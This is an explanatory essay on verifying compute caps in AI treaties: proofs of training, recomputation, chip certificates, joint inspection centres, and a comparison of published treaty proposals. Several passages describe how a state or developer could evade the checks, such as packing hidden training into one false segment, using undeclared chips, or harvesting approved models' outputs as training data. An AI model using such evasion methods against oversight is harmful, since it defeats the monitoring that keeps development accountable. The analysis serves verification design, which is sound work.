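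Perry and Zhukov rely on the databases that the United States and Russia already use to manage their warheads. They argue that both countries have strong reasons to keep these databases accurate, because an error could lead to a lost weapon and rival intelligence services might notice a second, false set of records. Cloud providers have a similar reason to bill accurately, but a developer that trains models in-house generates no bills, and an error in its own records wouldn't endanger anyone the way a misplaced warhead would.

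The best remedy is to seal each reading at the meter. A meter that both states had inspected could commit to each hour's reading and sign the commitment before the ministry saw it. The ministry could then prove facts about the readings but not replace them. Gopalakrishna built a software version of this, which binds a proof to a certificate that a specific program read the value, and tested it with a simulated certifying authority. A treaty would need physical meters that could resist tampering by a government that owned the building. Even then, the signed readings would cover only the chip-hours or electricity used by metered machines. The claim that the 5.6 million chip-hours at Strelsau went into a single run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would still rest on the ministry's word.

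## Can a state prove that a run happened as recorded?

Ruritania could support the ministry's account of the Strelsau run in three ways. Elphberg Labs, the customer, could give a mathematical proof of the training, let someone re-run parts of it, or train on chips that certify which program they ran.

| Method | What the verifier gets | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A short proof to check on its own computer | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
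| Recomputation | Saved copies of the model and its data, to re-run in part | The machines that do the re-run |
| Trusted hardware | A certificate signed by the chip | The company that made the chip |

Suppose the run consisted of 800,000 update steps, each lasting about five seconds and using 10^19 FLOP. In each step, the training program tests the model on a batch of examples, calculates how to change the weights to reduce its errors, and makes the change.

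### Turning a step into equations

A model with a single weight is enough to show how a proof of training works. It predicts a number y by multiplying an input x by its weight w. If w = 3, x = 2 and the right answer is y = 10, one update looks like this:

prediction: p = w × x = 6

error: e = p − y = −4

gradient: g = 2 × e × x = −16

new weight: w′ = w − g/16 = 4

The gradient shows which way to move the weight, and dividing it by 16 keeps the move small. Anyone who saw all seven numbers could check the four equations. In a zero-knowledge proof, Elphberg would publish commitments to the old weight, the new weight and the example. It would then prove to the verifier that it knows seven numbers that fit both the commitments and the equations, without revealing any of the numbers.

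A real step has the same structure with billions of weights. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, and each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method called sumcheck that checks a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds. The verifier sends a random number in each round, and a prover with a false sum would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table of correct pairs.

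Each training step must also start from the model that the previous step produced. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme that enforces this by including hashes of the model before and after each step in that step's proof. The developer then combines the proofs into a single short one. The scheme also proves that every batch came from a dataset the developer had sealed beforehand.

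### What proofs of training cost

According to Allen and colleagues, Garg and colleagues formulated the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training in 2023. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that practical versions at that time handled little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. In 2024, a system called Kaizen made it easier to combine proofs across many training steps, but it needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Another system, zkDL, could prove a step in under a second for a network of 10 million weights, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

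Language models are much larger. The November 2026 survey by Xia and colleagues covers VeriLoRA, a system that proves single training steps for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. One proof takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. VeriLoRA handles only low-rank fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

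If the same ratio held for the Strelsau run, proving all its steps would take 5.6 billion chip-hours, or 64 years using every chip in Ruritania. Proving a random sample of 300 steps would still take more than a third as much computing as the run itself.

Part of the reason is that AI chips are built for arithmetic on short, rounded numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs use exact whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, those values take up about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The step fits on one GPU only because the software processes the layers one at a time.

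### A design that checks instead of repeating

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way to avoid most of this cost. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times more expensive, but they think the problem is with those methods rather than with zero-knowledge proofs in general.

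Under this design, Elphberg would seal its starting weights, its dataset and a description of one training step before the run began. During the run, the chips would hash selected intermediate results, and devices on the network would hash the traffic between machines. An inspector could then pick any step. Elphberg would load the weights from that step, repeat the step on ordinary GPUs and feed the results into a proof program, which would check a random sample of them against the sealed hashes. A sample of 4,605 entries would almost certainly expose an error affecting 1% of the results. The proof program needs little compute because it doesn't repeat the training.

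The design also keeps a running count of FLOP. If F(t) is the total after step t, each proof has to show that:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP in step t, and F(t) ≤ cap

A step that took the total above the cap would have no valid proof. The description of the step also stays private, unlike in most proofs of training. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* notes that these usually hide the data and the weights but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

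Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. But they haven't built the system, and they expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. Their riskiest milestone is proving, at a realistic scale, the part of a step that calculates the gradients. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each word, so it would be hard to apply to Elphberg's three-stage run in the neighbouring state.

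Storage limits how far back an inspector can look. A copy of the 405-billion-weight model takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of the last 100 steps requires 81 terabytes. At five seconds a step, those copies cover about eight minutes of training. To answer a question about a step from last week, the developer would need to have kept every copy or be able to recreate that step exactly from an older copy.

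### Does a proof limit the FLOP used?

A complete chain of steps establishes how much computing went into changing the weights, but it can miss the computing used to produce the starting weights and the training data. The starting weights might come from an earlier run, so a verifier should require Elphberg to generate them from a random number that both sides chose. The training data might contain answers that another model produced. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, a perfect proof of every adjustment to the weights would cover only 3 × 10^25 of the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP that Elphberg used.

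A system published by Liang and colleagues in October 2026 lets a developer prove how well a finished model performs, but it does not check the training steps. The developer first commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how accurately the model with those weights predicts them. The developer must commit first because a developer who knew the texts in advance could train the model to do well on them.

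This approach takes much less computation because the amount needed doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. Proving the main operations for a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

But the result puts no upper limit on the FLOP used. One developer might need 8 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score and a less efficient one 1.2 × 10^26, and their proofs would look equally good. A state accused of exceeding a cap has to prove that its training run was small, while a very strong score might only suggest that the run was large. The state could also commit to a copy saved halfway through the run and hide the better model it trained afterwards.

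Proofs of results would suit the limits on pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, because these proofs measure that loss directly. A verifier would then need to know that the sealed model was the one in use.

### FlashProve and proofs of running a model

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model generated a particular reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

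*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the prototype's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.8 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

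These figures are for inference, in which the weights never change. FlashProve can't show that Elphberg trained a model, or how many FLOP the training took.

Such proofs could still help with compute accounting. Ruritania has to explain the 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP it declared for uses other than large training. If it committed to every reply its companies' models produced, inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7–9% to the GPU time, and inspectors could check a thousand proofs in under five hours.

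Rival governments would also have to examine the software. The team verified the protocol in Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

### Re-running part of the training

Recomputation, in which the verifier repeats some of the training, avoids the overhead of proofs. In Shavit's 2023 proposal, chips would occasionally save copies of the weights, which would tie a chip to a run. When inspectors chose one of these copies, its owner would have to produce a record of the training that led to it, including the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved along the way. The inspectors would load one checkpoint, re-run the training up to the next and compare their result with the saved one.

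If Elphberg saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the Strelsau run would have 800 segments of 7,000 chip-hours each. Re-running ten of them would take 70,000 chip-hours, or 1.25% of the original run.

Which segments the inspectors re-run matters more than how many. Suppose the run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for 2,000 segments, but Elphberg declared only 800. If it spread the missing training evenly, every declared segment would change the model about two and a half times as much as it should, and the first re-run would expose the fraud. The fraud would be harder to detect if Elphberg declared 799 segments truthfully and packed the other 1,201 into a single false one. Ten random re-runs would then have only a 1.25% chance of finding it. Inspectors should therefore also re-run the segments in which the weights changed most. They should always include the first segment, because weights normally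 change quickly at the start of training and a large jump there would attract less attention. A verifier who asks for zero-knowledge proofs of only a sample of steps faces the same problem.

### When honest results don't match

Repeating a training run exactly as recorded can still give slightly different numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 does the same. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Different chips add in different orders, and even the same chip may change the order from one run to the next. Over thousands of training steps, the differences can grow.

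One remedy is to force every machine to calculate in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. The slowdown can be much greater when developers split each layer of a model across several chips, because the settings that make communication between those chips repeatable reduce its bandwidth by 64–89%.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, run the same training on several types of GPU to measure how much the gradients normally differ, then set a limit on how far honest results can differ. A provider trains the model and commits to its checkpoints before learning which segments a committee will re-run. If the gradients differ by more than the limit, the provider fails the check.

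The method rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results when the training setup stayed the same. It detected every attack in the tests, including skipped data, lower-precision arithmetic and an attempt to plant hidden behaviour while staying within the limit. It worked with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, which reduced storage almost two-thousandfold compared with saving every step. Verification added 14.3% to the computation.

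Su and colleagues designed this method to protect a customer who pays for training and may get less than it paid for, whereas a foreign verifier using it under a treaty would worry that the state did more training than it declared. None of the attacks they tested involved extra training, although a segment that hid a thousand others would probably be easy to spot. The method also relies on a committee with an honest majority and on a deposit that a cheating provider would lose. A government that expected a strategic advantage from cheating wouldn't give that up to save a deposit, and two rival states would struggle to agree on the committee.

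Recomputation also exposes far more than a proof does, because the committee needs the data and checkpoints for every segment it re-runs. OVIG provides no data privacy during disputes. Elphberg could hardly send its checkpoints to a rival government, so the re-run would have to happen at a site from which neither side could take them.

### Certificates from chips

Confidential computing lets a user run a program on someone else's machine without the owner being able to see or change it. The processor encrypts the program's memory, calculates a hash of the code it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved program. If the hashes match, the verifier knows which code produced the output.

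Elphberg could train its model inside such a protected area, using a program that counted operations and released only the total. The ministry could instead put its sealed records through an approved program that would report whether any run exceeded the cap.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 verification researchers and engineers, reports that current versions of the technology are typically impractical for large-scale training and for models with several terabytes of weights. The verifier also has to trust the chip's designer and how it manages its keys. China would have to trust an American company to certify training on Nvidia chips, and the United States would face the same problem with Huawei's. Current designs also offer only limited protection against skilled physical attacks, so certificates from chips in a building that the inspected state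 controls are unlikely to be enough on their own.

### A data centre that both sides inspect

Harack and colleagues propose a joint data centre to reduce this dependence on one manufacturer and to keep the hardware out of the inspected state's sole control. Both states would check the building, the machines and the software before any secret information entered the centre.

For the Strelsau run, the test might go as follows:

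1. Elphberg commits to its checkpoints, data and training code while the run is in progress.
2. Afterwards, the two states draw the segments to re-run at random.
3. Elphberg brings the encrypted files for those segments to the joint data centre.
4. The machines confirm that the files match the commitments, re-run the segments and compare the results.
5. Both governments receive a single word, "match" or "mismatch", and the machines erase everything else.

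The facility could be small. A hundred H100s running at the original cluster's efficiency would re-run one segment in about three days and ten segments in about a month. A hundred chips are also far easier to inspect than the 5,000 that did the training.

The test programs would need as much scrutiny as the building. Someone who could write any test and run it many times could learn a secret through a long series of one-word answers. The two sides should therefore agree on the tests in advance and limit how often each side may run them.

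One joint building would be easier to secure than every data centre in both countries, although its security problems remain unsolved. The two states could also test models there, for example by comparing a sealed model's pretraining loss with a limit.

### Why a perfect proof can leave out a run

All three methods test whether a record is accurate, not whether the list of runs is complete. Suppose Ruritania proved every step of its seven declared runs, re-ran them all in the joint data centre and supplied a valid certificate from every chip used in them. If Elphberg had trained an eighth model on undeclared chips in a warehouse, none of this evidence would reveal it.

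A mathematical proof doesn't show when or where the computation ran. Elphberg could train a model abroad and use the proof to account for what the chips at Strelsau did in March, while those chips trained something else. The network devices in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues and the saved weights in Shavit's design address this problem by connecting the proved computation to particular machines.

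Inspectors would still need compute accounting even at known sites, because proofs for all seven runs would leave most of the year's computing unexplained. The Strelsau run used 5.6 million of Ruritania's 80 million active chip-hours.

Another approach limits a chip's free memory. At the May workshop, Mauricio Baker outlined a system in which chips would respond to queries about the contents of their memory or prove that they had erased it, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. If an inspector fills all the memory that the declared job doesn't need with random data, and the chip can promptly respond to queries about those data, it has no room for a second model. This would be strong evidence about that chip, but it wouldn't help inspectors find the warehouse. Lifland similarly argues that a developer can defeat almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on computers that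 nobody effectively monitors.

### Should verification start with inference only?

Because proofs of training are far from ready, some researchers want to begin with a simpler rule that monitored chips may only run approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, reports growing interest in this approach and says that a plan called AI 2040 recommends it as a first stage, followed by verified training.

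The rule has practical advantages. If a chip may not train at all, inspectors don't have to measure how much it trained or find out whether two runs belong together. Kimpson's current sensor was tested under such a rule. Sampling a few replies takes far less computing than re-running a segment of training, and FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times is high but much lower than VeriLoRA's thousandfold. Companies also have their own reasons to adopt the technology. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions that it could show whether a model in use is the one outsiders evaluated, and protect models against tampering by insiders.

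David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, since the verification tools aren't ready. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, which would make a treaty less costly and more likely. Much of this work is at an early stage. For example, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents a first high-level design for criticism before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

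The inference-only rule might also be fairly hard to evade for a while. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses measures such as erasing the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a newly trained model would disappear before anyone could copy all of it to another machine. Inspectors could also recompute outputs closely enough to leave less than 0.01% of the traffic for hidden messages, which would stop a developer from secretly sending out the answers it needed for reinforcement learning. The paper's author thinks any one of these measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to work around them, unless AI systems greatly sped up the research.

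Lui sees some use in inference-only verification but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it. Verifying training is arguably harder, she writes, but it would allow some training to continue. This matters under a national or per-run cap, because inference-only checks can't distinguish a legal training run from an illegal one. States with no other tools would have to choose between a complete ban on training on the monitored chips and a cap they couldn't verify.

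Approved models can also contribute to forbidden training. Elphberg could use one to answer millions of programming problems while appearing to serve a customer, then train a new model on the answers at a hidden site. Every reply would pass FlashProve's test. Recomputation could stop someone from hiding data in the replies, but it wouldn't prevent this, because the replies themselves are the training data.

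There is little evidence that these checks would work against a government. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage. Commercial technology already existed for fifteen, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. The ratings date from September, two months before Anthropic released FlashProve, but even a better proof wouldn't reveal chips the state hadn't declared.

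Ruritania could combine the two approaches by reserving 9,000 of its chips for approved models and allowing training on the other 1,000. The smaller group would need about ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors could concentrate their meters, re-runs and visits there. But Ruritania's companies would have to accept much slower training. Their seven runs last year would have taken the 1,000 chips almost four years.

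The choice also depends on how soon better tools arrive. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that about a year of preparation and a first year of protection would give governments two years to develop verification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they need three years for a proof of concept that covers only the simplest kind of frontier training. If both estimates are right, either the inference-only rule would have to stay in force longer than its supporters can be confident it would work, or governments would have to start funding proofs of training before signing an agreement.

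## What level of detail do published proposals ask for?

Most proposals for AI treaties rely on lists of chips, written reports and inspectors, because the researchers drafting them can't wait until proofs of training are available. None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared relies on a national total alone. The proposals differ on what a state or company must report, who reads the report and whether anyone has to name the customer.

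### Code and data for every run

The most demanding draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI. Within 120 days, each member would register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, giving its location, the type and number of chips, any serial numbers and how the chips are connected. Each member would update the register at least every 90 days and would need the treaty body's approval to move chips.

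Members would also report every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it began. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. If all 10,000 of Ruritania's chips worked on one job, they would pass the reporting threshold in 42 minutes.

This amounts to a third-rung run record plus the contents of the run, which is more than even the fifth rung of Ruritania's ladder contains. The articles on training, chips and chip use don't require anyone to name the customer, but the treaty body can ask for further documents. Article X requires that body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. It gives no other member the same right, so Ruritania would show its runs to both countries but couldn't count on seeing theirs.

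### Names in the providers' files

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate records for chips and for users. Chipmakers would report their production and sales to an international registry. A central database would then track who owns each chip, where it is and what the owner says it is for.

Anyone who wanted more than a set amount of computing from a cloud provider would have to prove their identity and describe the project, and the provider would log everything they ran under that identity. Regulators would inspect the logs, and providers would report suspicious activity without being asked. These are fifth-rung records, but most would stay in the provider's files. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine of TD Bank in 2024, for failures in its customer checks, as evidence that governments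 can enforce such duties.

Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* takes a similar approach, using licences. A brief from ControlAI, the campaign group behind that plan, would require a licence for any cloud provider or data centre above 10^17 FLOP/s, about a hundred H100s. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.

### Totals per model and sealed workloads

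Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes less detailed reporting. It would set a common standard for calculating and reporting the total FLOP used to train and operate AI models. If developers reported this for each model, the figure would cover every stage of building it, so Elphberg Labs could not honestly report its three linked runs as three small ones. Good reporting would also give a company some protection from stricter liability, an incentive that most of the other proposals lack.

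Companies would first give the details to their own government. In an example from the online edition of *Keep the Future Human*, the United States starts by asking companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, then introduces oversight and licensing within about a year. The government would know each developer's name from the licence, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan does not include customer checks by cloud providers.

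The remaining proposals focus on verification methods and leave the threshold to negotiators. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre keep a registry of what its chips did, for compute accounting and partial re-runs. Baker and colleagues would have states declare workloads in a form that keeps their contents confidential. Harack and colleagues let the form of the declaration depend on the rule and consider both direct and indirect verification.

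| Proposal | What the reports cover | Who receives them | Customer named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100s; runs above 10^22 FLOP, with code and data | Treaty body, then the United States and China | Not required |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Every advanced chip; computing by each large cloud user | International registry for chips; providers and regulators for users | Yes |
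| Miotti and colleagues | Hardware and customers at sites above 10^17 FLOP/s | Provider and national regulator | Yes |
| Aguirre | Total computing used to train and operate models | Licensing government | Developer only |
| Scher and Thiergart | Activity of each data centre's chips | Verifier | No |
| Baker and colleagues | Workloads on large clusters, kept confidential | Verifier, which mainly sees test results | No |
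| Harack and colleagues | Depends on the rule | Domestic agency or foreign verifier | No |

### Is the published count right?

Koopmanschap and Barten find that five of the eight proposals they cover include reporting of compute use: the two led by Scher, and those of Miotti, Aguirre and Baker. They find that two, those of Al Ramiah and Miotti, include customer checks by compute providers, so only the plan by Miotti and colleagues includes both.

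The first count is probably one too low. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have providers log all use by identified customers and open the logs to regulators, which amounts to reporting compute use. The comparison also doesn't credit their proposal with a registry of chip locations, although their database would record where each chip is. With both corrections, six of the eight proposals include reporting of use and all eight include a chip registry. Koopmanschap is an author of both the comparison and the proposal, so the omissions may come from how the comparison categorizes policies.

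Koopmanschap and Barten list customer checks under authorization, beside licences and approval before training, but list reporting of compute use under monitoring. They treat a customer's identity as grounds for granting or refusing access, whereas in Elphberg's case it was evidence that linked three runs.

### When the customer's name matters less

Of the eight proposals, only the draft by Scher and colleagues would bring all large clusters into monitored facilities, which is largely why it does not need customers' names.

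Suppose Elphberg tried the same trick under that draft, which bans training above 10^24 FLOP. It splits a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP into three equal stages and rents chips from a different provider for each. Every stage is far above the reporting threshold, so inspectors receive the code and data for all three in advance. At the second site, they can see that the program loads a partly trained model instead of starting from random numbers. They can ask where the model came from and compare it with the copy the treaty body may demand from the first site.

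The inspectors have linked the stages through the model, so they don't need to know who paid. This would work even if Elphberg had sold the half-trained model to another company, in which case customer records would not link the stages. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Miotti and colleagues need customers' names because their providers would not normally examine the code and data. If a verifier can't see inside a job, the customer's identity is one of the few things that can connect it to another job.

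Names would still help with small jobs. The draft requires no report or approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, so Elphberg could split its training into more than 120 pieces and avoid the advance review. The data centres would still have to account for how their chips were used, but inspectors might not notice that the small jobs belonged together. With names, they could add up each owner's jobs and see the pattern much more easily.

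A rule about who may use the chips would also require customers' names. The draft bans sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement, but it lets companies from those countries rent chips in member countries, because inspectors already monitor those chips. Scher and colleagues mention banning such rentals only as a possible further step, though Koopmanschap and Barten treat the ban as part of the draft. A ban would require every provider to find out where its customers came from and who owned them.

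The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario presented as a recommendation and not a prediction, also centres on monitored sites. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan tracks 98.5% of chips through audited "whitesites", according to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

The other 1.5% would amount to about 300,000 untracked chips if applied to the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count. If these chips were as fast as H100s and somebody could run them together at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten days. In practice, many would probably be scattered among small owners. But a cloud provider's customer records would not reveal them either, because nobody rents out chips that are officially unaccounted for.

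### The case for starting with totals

Governments could exchange totals without waiting for new technology or giving foreigners access to their companies' code. Even Scher and colleagues, whose final draft demands so much, sketch a path that starts with modest disclosure:

- The United States and China first make limited declarations about their AI hardware, chips and research.
- They then give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the purpose of each system and the locations and capacities of data centres. They also give notice of major training runs. Other countries volunteer the number of their data centres and of their models above agreed thresholds.
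- Only after this do the two countries lead negotiations on a cap and test ways to verify how chips are used.

Scher and colleagues present this as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. They argue that it resembles how earlier arms control developed and lets governments act before they are willing to accept the full agreement. Officials would also gain practice in counting FLOP the same way, and the two countries' forms could become templates for other countries.

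Governments might stop at the first stage, with totals that can't reveal a breach of a per-run cap, while chips spread and algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues warn about such a delay and acknowledge that bringing chips under control in stages gives states more opportunities to hide some.

Supporters of a gradual start can reply that states should take the steps in a different order for chips than for training. For existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose a fast timetable:

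| Time after the agreement starts | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100s |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 H100s |
| Day 100 | Above 100 H100s |
| Two years | Above 16 H100s |

Relatively few sites hold most of the world's AI chips, so the first days of counting would cover most of the computing power. A chip that disappears before anyone counts it may stay hidden for years. But if a state starts itemising its training runs only in the second year, other states lose one year of detail. The objection is therefore much stronger against delaying the chip register than against starting with training totals.

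### The case for a neutral record keeper

Someone has to see individual runs to check a per-run cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that even chips that limit their own computing would not remove the need for coordinated checks, since a developer could split a large run among them. A body with run records from every member could look for parts of a split run, even when they ran in different countries.

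Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a chip-tracking body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or Intelsat. They describe Intelsat as tracking satellites worldwide without being a formal regulator. The new body might have no power over governments. It would set standards, keep the registry and warn national regulators, which could then seize chips or cut off an offender's supplies. User logs would stay with the providers, so giving run records to an international body would go beyond their proposal.

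One objection is that the United States and China may refuse to rely on a body that neither controls. The draft by Scher and colleagues supports this objection. Its treaty body collects more information than any other in these proposals, but mostly passes it to the two governments, which each make their own assessment with help from their intelligence services. A surprise inspection needs the consensus of a council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

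One reply is that a neutral body can examine sensitive material without keeping a copy. Under the same draft, officials may review code and data at the training site, the site logs their access, and inspectors may not take away data or storage devices. If code and data never left the site, the body would have little more than run records to pass on. Negotiators could also replace the unfiltered sharing with the draft's rule for surprise inspections, that inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the agreement.

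This protects datasets and model weights fairly well, because nobody can memorize terabytes of data. It protects a new training method less well, because a skilled inspector might understand the method in an afternoon and remember it.

### The case for letting only machines read the details

If a machine that both sides trust could read the full record and report only whether the state complied, the state could prove compliance without revealing the record to the other side. Several of the proposals suggest checks of this kind. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes "attested training", a procedure that would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computing used to make a model. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, published in March 2026, also identifies a need for checks that don't expose code, weights or training data.

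A simpler machine could enforce a limit without examining the work. Under offline licensing, which Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend developing, each chip receives a fixed budget of FLOP and slows down or stops when the budget runs out. Suppose each of Ruritania's 10,000 chips receives a licence for 10^21 FLOP, about a month's work at 40% utilisation. The licences add up to 10^25 FLOP, so other governments know the most that those chips can do before the next renewal. The licences would give these governments a well-supported total but no record of individual runs, so they couldn't tell whether the chips trained one model at the cap or answered millions of questions.

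Scher and Thiergart also favoured limits on the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, which would be enough to send text to users but not to share a large training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more doubtful, citing research in which Google DeepMind trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

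The main objection to relying on machines is that the best ones don't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order" and say most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research. Al Ramiah and colleagues think offline licensing could be ready within a year if manufacturers added it through a software update, but they rate that version's resistance to tampering as low. For stronger controls built into chips, Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate was published a year or more earlier. The plan in *AI 2040* allows one to two years for verification that doesn't depend on trust.

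Supporters can answer that people could do much of the work in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. In the later draft, inspectors stay at the data centres until better tools are ready, and operators must switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify. Scher and colleagues also think engineers could add secure monitoring to existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips. Machine checks would therefore arrive sooner if states began by declaring what they own.

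During those years, however, states would still have to accept the foreign inspectors that the machines were supposed to replace. Scher and colleagues would reduce the problem at military and intelligence sites by using more automated checks and giving inspectors less access. They concede that unequal treatment could weaken the agreement if members saw it as unfair.
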